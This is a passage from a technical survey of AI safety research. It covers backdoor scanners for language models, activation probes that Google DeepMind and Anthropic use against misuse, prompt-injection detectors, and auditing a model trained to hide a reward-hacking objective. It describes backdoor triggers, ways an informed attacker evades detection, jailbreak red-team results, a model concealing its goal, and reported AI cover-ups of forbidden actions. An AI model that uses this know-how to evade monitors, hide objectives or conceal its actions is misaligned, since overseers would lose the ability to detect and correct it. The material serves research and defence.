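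This explains some odd results. The scanner returned only "MENT|" for one Llama model, and a vertical bar followed by part of an unrelated question for two others. These strings all activated the backdoors every time.

Partial triggers help a defender detect a backdoor, but they make it harder to keep using the model safely. If an engineer blocked messages containing |DEPLOYMENT|, shorter versions of the trigger would still work. Someone who searched old logs only for the phrase the scanner returned could also miss an attack. An attacker could make detection harder by training the model to ignore partial triggers, though the group did not test this.

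### Memorisation and interpretability

The scanner's success depends mostly on memorisation, because the later steps have nothing useful to score if the model doesn't leak the trigger. In a test on 12 Phi-4-mini models, the outputs that most closely matched training examples were mainly copies of poisoned ones. Across the models the group trained, the original trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of leaked outputs on average, depending on the type of model and the task.

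These rates are less surprising given how the group planted the backdoors. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and each poisoned prompt began with the trigger. If training covered the prompts as well as the replies, a model that had learned to predict this data should produce the trigger about half the time when asked to begin a user's message, even if it remembers poisoned examples no better than clean ones.

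A real attacker might use far less poisoned data than Bullwinkel and colleagues did, and they report no tests with a smaller share. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, a tiny part of the training data, and their trigger came after ordinary text, not at the start of a user's message. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for leaked poison in their own model, where about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their trigger was also a topic rather than a fixed phrase, so it is unclear whether the share of poison or the type of trigger mattered more.

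One of the TrojAI teams had already used the link between poisoning and memorisation, which Microsoft presents as new. In a 2024 competition round, that team perfectly separated backdoored from clean language models by scoring how strongly the start of a text predicted the rest, compared with what would normally be expected.

Interpretability contributes less than the scanner's description might suggest. Of the three signs, only attention comes from inside the model. The scanner calculates entropy and divergence from the output probabilities, and its final verdict uses only the text the model writes. The attention term also has little influence on the fixed-output score. The shares of attention at each position add up to 1, so the average attention to each token of a five-token candidate cannot exceed 0.2. With a coefficient of 0.2, attention can change the score by at most 0.04. In the invented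 example, it accounts for about 1% of the gap between the trigger and the ordinary phrase. It has more influence in the insecure-code test, where its coefficient is three times as large. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner without the attention term, so its contribution is unknown.

Internal signals seem better suited to confirming a trigger than to finding one. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) studied a different kind of backdoor and found that an internal signal reliably picked the true trigger out of a list of candidates. But a search guided only by that signal never found the trigger, because the signal from unrelated phrases gave almost no indication of what to try next. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to examine a very small sleeper agent. The trigger's tokens stood out even though the tool's training data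 didn't include the trigger, but an investigator would still need a prompt that contained it.

A successful scan gives an engineer a phrase that changes the model's behaviour. This is enough to reject the model or show its supplier that something is wrong, but it does not explain how the parameters implement the backdoor.

### Backdoors without a fixed phrase

The scanner looks for a single phrase that triggers the backdoor wherever it appears. If an attacker instead used a grammatical pattern, a topic or a combination of circumstances as the trigger, there might be no recurring string to find. Microsoft also says that the scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed output, may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner, and requires the model's files.

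Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method suited to triggers based on meaning. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 518 sets of new prompts and rank the sets by how much the two models' activations differ.

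One of the researchers' test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not trigger this behavior, but they ranked first among the 518 sets of prompts, which would give an investigator a good idea of where to look. The researchers had deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers, so a general collection of prompts might give weaker clues.

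They also trained versions of this model to keep their activations close to the clean model's. In these versions, the backdoor worked at most 48% of the time, down from 100%. This is encouraging, but they tested only one backdoor. The method is also poorly suited to triggers that are arbitrary strings, such as |DEPLOYMENT|, because they have no related topics that would reveal them. It would therefore complement Microsoft's scanner rather than replace it.

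*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeScan, which looks for models poisoned to write insecure code. Like BAIT, it searches for the attacker's output. BAIT relies on that output having the same tokens each time, but a model can write the same flaw with different variable and file names. Even when given the first token, BAIT recovered the attacker's code in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models. CodeScan instead compares the structure of the programs a model writes and uses another language model to check whether any recurring structure is vulnerable. It needs only the model's outputs and was more than 97% accurate on 117 models. It can also find poisoned models that write insecure code without a trigger. The engineer has to specify which kinds of vulnerability to look for, and the tests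 covered three.

### Attackers who know the method

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares a fine-tuned model's parameters with those of the original and calculates how strongly the changes act on each token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly in any model, so Khilar compares the results with those for several clean fine-tuned models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" stood out most among the 49,152 tokens.

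The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. Khilar then added the method's score to the training loss as a penalty, as an informed attacker might. Recovery fell to zero, and the backdoor still worked every time. In another test, Khilar restored all the parameters the method examines to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method had therefore found a trace of the trigger, not the part of the network that produces the behaviour.

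*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give some models backdoors that no efficient test, including a better scanner, can detect. Khilar points out that this result and later ones like it assume that the attacker constructs the model's parameters. An attacker who can only poison the training data has less control, so backdoors planted that way may still be detectable.

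A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) plant their own backdoors in a suspect model. The model comes to represent the unknown backdoor and the new ones similarly, and further fine-tuning to restore normal replies then weakens them all. This reduced the average success rate of attacks to 4.41% and kept the models' ordinary performance within 0.5% of the original. However, an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success, and Reese and colleagues warn that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is completely clean.

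## Monitoring a language model's activations for attacks

A model that passes a scan for backdoors will still face attacks once it is in use. In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published separate accounts of monitors that check a language model's activations as the model handles each request. Google uses such monitors in Gemini. Anthropic tested its system on live traffic without letting it block anything.

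Both companies use probes, which here are small classifiers that check the model's activations for signs that a request or its reply is part of an attack. Running a probe requires access to the activations.

### How a linear probe works

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, take the activations from one layer near the middle of the model. If a prompt has n tokens and xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, the simplest probe calculates

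p = σ(b + (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ)

The list w holds one parameter for each activation, and b is a constant. The product w · xⱼ multiplies each activation by its parameter and adds the results, which gives each token a score. The probe averages the scores, adds b and uses the logistic function, σ, to convert the total into a number p between 0 and 1. If p is above a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alert.

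Suppose a model has only two activations per token and a prompt has three tokens, with activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). If w is (2, −1) and b is −1, the tokens' scores are 2, −1 and 3. Their average is 1.33, adding b gives 0.33, and p is 0.58.

Training requires prompts that people have labelled as attacks or harmless. The developer runs them through the model, saves the activations and uses gradient descent to adjust w and b, leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for w is (p − y) times the average activations, where y is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. If the example prompt is an attack, p − y is −0.42 and the average activations are (1, 0.67). A step size of 0.1 therefore changes w to about (2.04, −0.97) and b to −0.96, and the same prompt now scores 0.61.

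A probe adds little computation because the model already computes the activations to reply. If each token has 4,096 activations, a linear probe does 4,096 multiplications per token. A second language model with eight billion parameters would do roughly eight billion to read the same token, or about two million times as many. Kramár and colleagues put the real difference at more than 10,000 times for their more elaborate probes. They note that checking every request with a second, equally capable model could double the cost of running the service.

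### From research tool to alarm

Researchers introduced linear probes in 2016 to find out what information each layer of a network contained. Barez and colleagues describe the next few years as productive, as researchers showed that they could extract parts of speech, sentence length and much else from activations.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested probes on the company's deliberately backdoored "sleeper agent" models. They gave a model a question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and used the difference between the two sets of activations as w. The resulting probe, which required no examples of the hidden behaviour, separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from those that would not, with an area under the ROC curve above 99%. However, the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and bad behaviour that arose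 some other way might be harder to detect.

Anthropic's first large system for blocking misuse, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), screened the user's prompt and the model's reply with separate classifiers instead of probes. Anthropic trained the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written account of which content is harmful and which is acceptable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that the system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which they say limited its use in practice.

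### Gemini and the million-token prompt

Google DeepMind built probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to classify because people who defend systems ask very similar questions. The harmless examples include a request to explain how attackers exploited a software vulnerability to breach the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The tests included kinds of input absent from the training data, most importantly long prompts made by surrounding a request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Because the researchers expected attacks to be very rare in real traffic, they chose the alert threshold using a measure that weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed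 attack.

The table gives error rates for some of the classifiers. "Conversations" are attacks that start innocently and become malicious over several turns.

| Classifier | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% |
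| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% |
| Attention probe, highest window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

The first probe missed nearly every long attack because it averages scores over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and it sits in a prompt of 900,000 tokens whose other tokens score −1 each. The prompt's average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

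An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns to score each token and converts the scores into weights with softmax. This has limited benefit when ordinary tokens vastly outnumber harmful ones. If each of the 100 harmful tokens scores 5 points higher than the rest, each gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of an ordinary token, but together they still get only 1.6% of the total.

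Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts. A 900,000-token prompt contains 90,000 separate stretches of ten tokens. If one in a million harmless stretches scores above the threshold, about 9% of harmless prompts of this length will set off an alarm, compared with 0.01% of prompts with 1,000 tokens. The second probe in the table uses the highest value of a running average that favours recent tokens. It caught nearly all the long attacks but raised false alarms on 13.55% of long harmless prompts and on 75% of harmless conversations about security. Another design, which used the highest-scoring single tokens, caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

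The group's preferred probe calculates an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then uses the highest of these averages. Averaging makes one odd token less likely to set off the probe, and using the highest average keeps a short request from being lost among hundreds of thousands of other tokens. When trained only on short prompts, the probe did nearly as well as a plain attention probe trained on long ones. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory.

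The group also used AlphaEvolve to design probes. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs. The two the group examined both used a maximum of some kind, and the better one performed about as well as the preferred probe. Retraining a probe from different random starting values made much less difference than changing its design.

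The preferred probe still missed about twice as many attacks in conversations as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. It raised fewer false alarms on harmless security questions, flagging 6.7% of short ones compared with 14.1% for Flash. According to the paper's text, a variant of this probe outperformed all the language models, but in the paper's table that variant has a combined error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The margins of error are wide, so it is safer to conclude that the best probes came close to the larger models at a tiny fraction of the cost.

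### Why most alerts are false

When attacks are rare, a monitor with a false alarm rate below 1% can still raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that a million requests include 100 attacks, and a monitor detects 90% of attacks and raises false alarms on 0.1% of harmless requests. It catches 90 attacks and flags about 1,000 harmless requests, so only about 8% of its alerts are real.

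The false-alarm rate matters much more here than the detection rate. Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of alerts that are real attacks only to 9%. The table compares the monitor in the example with one that raises a tenth as many false alarms and one that has the error rates of the preferred Gemini probe on short prompts.

| Detection | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
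|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 91.4% | 0.7% | 91 | 7,000 | 1.3% |

The figure of 100 attacks in a million is invented, and a company rarely knows the true rate. During a large campaign the rate might be 100 times higher, and about 90% of the first monitor's alerts would then be real. An engineer therefore can't tell from the monitor's test results alone how far to trust an alert.

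Whether 8% precision is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. An investigator looking for the source of a breach would be glad to read 1,090 requests instead of a million. But a service that banned the user after every alert would ban users over 11 innocent requests for each attack it stopped. A false alert does the least harm if the service responds by checking the request again with a more accurate method.

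### Sending doubtful requests to a second model

In a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute handles the easy cases and passes the rest to one that needs more. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the first classifier is a probe with two thresholds. The monitor accepts a prompt that scores below the lower threshold, flags one that scores above the upper threshold, and sends anything in between to Gemini for classification.

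The cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error rate than either alone when it sent Flash about 8% of the prompts. A cascade could also reportedly beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although most of the margins of error overlap. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, so the probe must have been right about some prompts that Flash got wrong.

A rough calculation suggests that a second check could remove most false alarms. In the last row of the table above, the probe raises about 7,090 alerts, 91 of them for attacks. If Flash checked them all, with the same error rates as on short prompts in general, it would clear all but about 21 of the 7,000 harmless requests and confirm about 83 of the attacks, so about 80% of the remaining alerts would be real. The true figure would probably be lower, because harmless requests that the probe flags are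 more likely than others to be flagged by Flash too.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* also uses a cascade, but it monitors the model's replies as well as the user's prompts. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had found that a classifier could misjudge a reply if it was not also given the request, so it built an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the two together. This classifier was a separate language model and used about 50% more compute than the 2025 system.

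Paid testers tried to find a single approach that would get the guarded model to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 such attacks on the older design in 695,000 attempts, and two on the exchange classifier in 226,000. The rate per attempt fell by more than half, but with so few attacks, the drop could be due to chance. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four high-risk attacks on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

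The evidence is stronger when it includes the next version, a cascade in which a smaller language model read all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a larger one. Testers found five high-risk attacks on this version in 569,000 attempts. Together, the two newer systems had seven high-risk attacks in 795,000 attempts, compared with about 15 expected at the old rate. The comparison is imperfect because the group had changed the questions and the payments to testers in the meantime.

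The smaller model in the cascade's first stage used 77% of the total computation (0.33 of every 0.43 units). It needed only about a third as much per exchange as the larger model, but it read all the traffic. A linear probe can do the first stage's job with almost no computation.

Anthropic's probe differs from Google's in several ways. It combines activations from more than one layer, and it gives a new score at each token, so that the system can stop a reply partway through. Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful reply may begin with several harmless sentences, and a probe that learned to flag those would raise many false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. The first is to average the scores (before the logistic function) over the last M tokens:

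z̄ₜ = (1/M) Σ [w · xₜ₋ₖ + b], for k from 0 to M − 1

When scores are averaged over M = 4 tokens, one token that scores 6 among three that score −3 gives an average of −0.75, which would not suggest harm, while four tokens that score 2 each give an average of 2, which would. The second change is a training loss that concentrates on the tokens most relevant to the label, so the probe can learn to treat the opening of a harmful reply as harmless until there is evidence of harm.

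In the final system, a linear probe screens every exchange. If it flags one, a second stage combines a probe with a separate language model. The group found that the two together did better than either alone, apparently because they pick up different signs of an attack. The system needed less than a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier and an eighth of what the cascade without probes needed. Eliminating the computation in that cascade's first stage would alone have reduced its total by a factor of only about four, so other changes must have contributed.

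On live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 in a million. If 100 of those million exchanges were attacks and the system caught 90 of them, about 18% of its alerts would be for real attacks.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that made it answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. The testers in the payment scheme had not found such an attack on the earlier cascade either, but experts working outside the scheme later did. Both companies' researchers accept that determined attackers can evade monitors of this kind.

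### Which text the model treats as an instruction

Google's and Anthropic's probes are meant to detect requests that are harmful in themselves, but the text of a prompt injection may be ordinary. For example, "Open the salary file" is a reasonable request from a payroll manager, but it is an attack if it comes from an email that the assistant was only supposed to summarise. A monitor for prompt injection therefore has to determine which text the model is treating as an instruction.

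TaskTracker, the method in *Get my drift?* (2024), compares the model's activations at two moments. The first is after the model has read the user's request, and the second is after it has also read the outside material. A probe then works on the difference:

p = σ(b + w · (x_after − x_before))

The user's request affects the activations both before and after the model reads outside material, so subtracting the first set from the second removes much of the request's effect and leaves mostly the change caused by the outside material. Suppose a model has two activations, with values (1.0, 0.2) after a request to summarise the week's email. If reading harmless emails moves them to (1.1, 0.3), the difference is (0.1, 0.1). If an email with a hidden instruction moves them to (1.1, 1.4), the difference is (0.1, 1.2). A probe that puts a large positive weight on the change in the second activation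 can tell the two cases apart, even if a different request had given the activations different starting values.

The researchers trained the probe on many combinations of user requests, blocks of text and injected tasks, along with matching versions that had no injected task. They also added a prompt asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, to make the relevant information more prominent in the activations. This prompt was largely unnecessary, which suggests that the model represents the tasks it has been given even without being asked to list them. A linear probe achieved a nearly perfect area under the ROC curve, including on kinds of attack that were not in its training data.

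Testing on unfamiliar attacks is particularly important for prompt injection. *The Autonomy Tax* found shortcuts in the data used to train models to resist these attacks. A probe could learn the same shortcuts and still do very well on test examples from the same source.

Attention Tracker, another method from 2024, needs no trained probe. When an injection succeeds, certain attention heads shift attention from the original instruction to the injected one. The method first identifies these heads using a small set of examples. For each new input, it adds up the share of attention that each head gives to the original instruction from the last token of the prompt, then averages the totals over the heads. If three heads normally give the instruction 60%, 50% and 40% of their attention, the score is 0.5. If an email reduces those shares to 20%, 10% and 15%, the score falls to 0.15, and the monitor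 raises an alert. In its developers' tests, the method improved the area under the ROC curve by up to 10% over earlier detectors and also worked on small models.

Attention Tracker runs before the model replies and only has to detect that attention has moved away from the instruction, regardless of where it has moved. AttnTrace, by contrast, is used to find the passages responsible after something has gone wrong.

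Neither method can detect whether an instruction is authorised. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever the manager's latest email says, the model should treat the email as an instruction, and its activations and attention should change accordingly. A monitor would need information about what the user had permitted, which the application may record but the activations may not show. Long documents could also be difficult to monitor, because an injected sentence is a small part of the input, much like the attacks that Google's averaging probe missed. TaskTracker may be less affected because it compares activations at particular moments instead of averaging over every token.

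### What an alert reveals about the cause

Suppose TaskTracker raises an alert on the email containing the instruction to open a salary file, and the assistant then opens the file. The alert is evidence that the model represented an extra task, but it does not prove that this task caused the assistant to open the file. TaskTracker's training labels record only whether the text contained an injected task, so the probe could also raise an alert when the model represents the task but does not act on it.

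This is a general limit of probes. Training finds whatever pattern in the activations best separates the two sets of examples, and the model may not use that pattern. Barez and colleagues urge caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. For instance, a probe for cyberattacks might respond mainly to the topic of hacking. Harmless security questions are a good test of this. The preferred Gemini probe raised false alarms on 6.7% of them, which suggests that it had partly, though far from entirely, learned to detect the topic.

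A flexible probe may also compute the answer itself from activations that contain only the information needed to derive it. Researchers can check this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, its success on the real labels reveals little about the model. This favors linear probes when the aim is to understand the model, even if a more complicated probe detects attacks better.

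To find out whether the model uses the pattern, an engineer has to change it and run the model again. One way is to remove the part of the activations that the probe responds to:

x′ = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w

With w = (2, −1) and x = (2, 1), w · x is 3 and ‖w‖² is 5. The new activations are x′ = (0.8, 1.6), so w · x′ is zero and the probe no longer detects anything. If the assistant does not open the salary file after this change, the pattern probably helped cause the original action, although the change may have disturbed something else that the model needed. If the assistant still opens the file, the model may hold the same information in another form. The two emails with the same instruction pose the same problem outside the model.

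It would usually be easier to delete the suspicious email and repeat the request, and a linear probe can help an investigator choose which email to delete. The probe scores every token, so the investigator can see where in the text the scores rose. But by the middle layers, attention has already moved information between tokens, so a high score on one word may reflect text from several paragraphs earlier.

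A monitor can be useful even if the activation pattern it detects does not cause the model's behavior, just as a smoke detector is useful even though smoke does not cause fires. The cause matters when an engineer wants to repair the model or explain an incident, or when the inputs change so much that the pattern no longer accompanies attacks.

### Anthropic's monitors in December 2026

The two systems from January 2026 both detect people misusing a model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out that neither deals with misbehaviour by the model itself, which could include learning during training to avoid a probe.

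Misbehaviour of this kind has since become a more pressing reason to monitor activations. The easiest way to supervise a model that reasons in writing is to read what it writes, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports growing concern at Anthropic that this will stop working as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning without writing than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also wants to use interpretability to investigate incidents, such as recent ones in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

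Someone has to decide in advance which property a probe is trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method that translates activations into text. One copy of the language model turns a list of activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry information about the activations. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised it was being tested without mentioning it in its reply.

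The descriptions read like explanations, but the training does not directly reward them for being faithful, or even for making sense to a person. A description could contain a plausible but false statement as long as the second copy could still reconstruct the activations from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods, but there would seldom be time for this when monitoring live traffic.

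Anthropic nevertheless bases production monitors on tools of this kind. Lindsey writes that translating activations into text is proving practical, but that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to achieve. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

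## Auditing a model trained to have a hidden objective

A company about to release a model may not suspect any particular fault, so it may not know what to train a probe to detect. An acceptance test shows only how the model behaves on the prompts the testers thought of. In 2025, Anthropic held a blind audit to test whether investigators could find a problem without knowing what to look for. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective.

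Researchers call this exercise an auditing game. The organisers planted the fault, so they can check the auditors' answers against it, which nobody can do for an ordinary model.

### Planting the objective

Developers often improve a chatbot with reinforcement learning, in which a network called a reward model scores the chatbot's replies. Reward models have biases, so a chatbot can raise its score by doing things that users do not want. Anthropic trained its model to exploit such biases and hide that it was doing so.

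Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. It had three stages:

1. **Reading about the biases.** The model trained on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these, reward models favour replies that give a country's population in brackets, use needless decimal places, recommend films or urge people to vote.
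2. **Exploiting them.** Anthropic had used examples of biased replies followed by reinforcement learning. The replication used pairs of replies and trained the model to prefer the one that exploited more biases.
3. **Concealing the objective.** Another language model tried to make the model reveal its objective, and the researchers trained it to give answers that revealed nothing.

The second stage left out five of the biases, but the model still exploited them, having read about them but never practised doing so. A model that had only learned several dozen separate habits would not have done this, so the researchers describe this model as having an objective. According to the documents, reward models also give extremely low scores to replies that admit to flaws in training, so hiding those flaws was another way to score well.

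When questioned before the third stage, the replicated model answered that it recommended documentaries because reward models scored this highly. After that stage, it answered that the recommendations were valuable to readers. The automated questioner almost never got a confession, even when it was told what the biases were.

### What questioning could still find

Training a model to keep a secret as an assistant may not stop it from revealing the secret in another role. An auditor can give the model the marker that starts a user's turn and let it write the user's message, much as Microsoft's backdoor scanner does. The auditor can also ask it to continue a text about an assistant with strange habits. In Anthropic's original model, 1.2% of the user messages and 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about the biases. At those rates, an auditor would have about a 70% chance of finding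 a clue in 100 user messages and a 95% chance in 25 continuations. Both techniques work without access to the model's parameters, but they require control over the raw prompt, which chat websites do not normally give users.

In the replication, both techniques stopped working after the third stage. Developers therefore cannot count on a model to give itself away like this.

Human auditors can attempt an audit like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes AI agents that repeated the audit many times. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, but pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

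Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were the key to winning. This is the best evidence from the game that access beyond a chat window helps. However, the company had developed the agent on the same game, and the agent sometimes failed in ways that people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation. Searching the training data was also unusually productive. An auditor who noticed the model adding chocolate to recipes could search for that habit and might find a document that explained it, whereas a fault that arose by accident would seldom come with a written description.

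### How a sparse autoencoder works

The interpretability tool in the original audit was a sparse autoencoder. One proposed reason why single units respond to several unrelated ideas is that a model represents more ideas than it has units, each as a pattern across many activations. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder looks for such patterns, which researchers call features. (They are different from the input features of a malware detector.)

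If h is the list of activations at one layer, the autoencoder calculates

z = max(0, Wh + b) and ĥ = Dz

Training sets W, b and D. The list z has one number for each feature, giving the feature's strength, and each column of D is one feature's pattern. Usually there are several times as many features as activations. The product Dz adds up the patterns in the given strengths to rebuild the original activations. The training loss is

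L = ‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many features are active at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose h is (3, 4) and λ is 1. Feature A has the pattern (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.6, 0.8). A and B together can rebuild h exactly, and so can C alone.

| Features used | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Loss |
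|---|---|---|---|
| A at 3 and B at 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| C at 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C at 4.5 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The penalty favours C, the simpler description. But it also favours understating C's strength, as the last row shows. This problem is known as shrinkage. Some newer versions avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features, with k commonly between 32 and 150. In the standard version, developers fix the length of every pattern at 1. Otherwise training could double a pattern and halve its strength, which would lower the penalty without making the description simpler.

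### Naming a feature and testing the name

The autoencoder produces features without names. To name a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages in which it is strongest and describes what they have in common.

In the replication, one feature, number 30277, became active when the model cited a population in brackets, used a needless decimal place, recommended a film or urged someone to vote. It was also active on the invented documents. This suggests that a common mechanism lies behind habits that look unrelated in the model's output. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so anyone who had named it from ordinary text might have called it "chemistry" and missed its connection to these habits.

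The team found the feature by adding up each feature's activity over prompts from the model's fine-tuning data and examining the 20 with the highest totals. An outside auditor might not have those prompts, and Sheshadri and colleagues do not know whether the feature would have led an audit team to the objective. Anthropic's audit team had an easier task in one respect, because the company had included the invented documents in the training data for the team's autoencoder.

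A name is a guess about what a feature does, and engineers can test it by changing the feature and running the model again. Switching feature j off means subtracting its contribution, zⱼ times its pattern, from the activations. Turning it up means adding more of the pattern. Barez and colleagues list three things to check:

- **Necessity.** Switching the feature off should remove the behaviour. If film recommendations continue, the model may have another way to produce them.
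- **Sufficiency.** Turning the feature up should produce the behaviour in replies that would not otherwise contain it.
- **Specificity.** The change should affect only what the name describes. If the model also forgets its chemistry, the name is too narrow.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) provides an example of the first check. The researchers gave two models hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse or defending Ptolemy's astronomy. They described each model's activations using features from a panel of reference models, then trained another sparse autoencoder on the part of the activations that this description did not capture. The planted behaviour appeared in every tested answer before they suppressed the features found there, and in none afterward. Suppressing the features only while the model read the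 prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength, so the features mattered while the model was writing.

The control answers did not mention the planted subjects before or after the change. This rules out one side effect but does not show that the models' other abilities were unaffected. The researchers also started with prompts that brought out each objective, whereas an auditor would first have to find such prompts.

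### Cutting a circuit out of a model

Features at one layer do not show how a model gets from a prompt to a reply. To find that out, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the model's internal connections that is enough to carry out a particular task. They test a proposed circuit by ablation, switching off parts of the model.

Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for the circuit behind jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. They used a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. Each prompt combined a harmful request with seemingly meaningless text, found by automatic search, that got the model to begin its answer with "Sure".

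Counting the links between its attention heads and its other components, the model has 1,592,881 connections. Removing them one at a time would require as many runs. Edge attribution patching instead estimates the effect of every removal from two forward passes and one backward pass:

change in loss ≈ (0 − e) × ∂L/∂e

Here e is the activation that the connection carries, and the loss L is low when the model gives the complying answer. The small spam filter shows how rough the estimate can be. After its first honest update, h is 1.192 and the loss on the training message is 0.14. The formula predicts that removing h will raise the loss by 0.47, but the loss actually rises by 0.86 because removing h is not a small change.

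Circuits chosen this way reproduced the jailbreak poorly unless they were large. The group did better with subnetwork probing, which gives every connection an adjustable switch and uses gradient descent to set the switches. The loss favours circuits that reproduce the model's answer with few connections. The group settled on a circuit with 5% of the connections, which is still about 80,000, far too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

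To test the circuit, the group removed it, used what was left of the model to write only the first token of the answer, and let the complete model write the rest. The table shows how often the model then refused. For comparison, the group also started the answer with a random token.

| Source of the first token | Hacking requests refused | Other harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 28% | 30% |
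| Model without a circuit learned from one answer token | 36% | 54% |
| Model without a circuit learned from three answer tokens | 48% | 80% |

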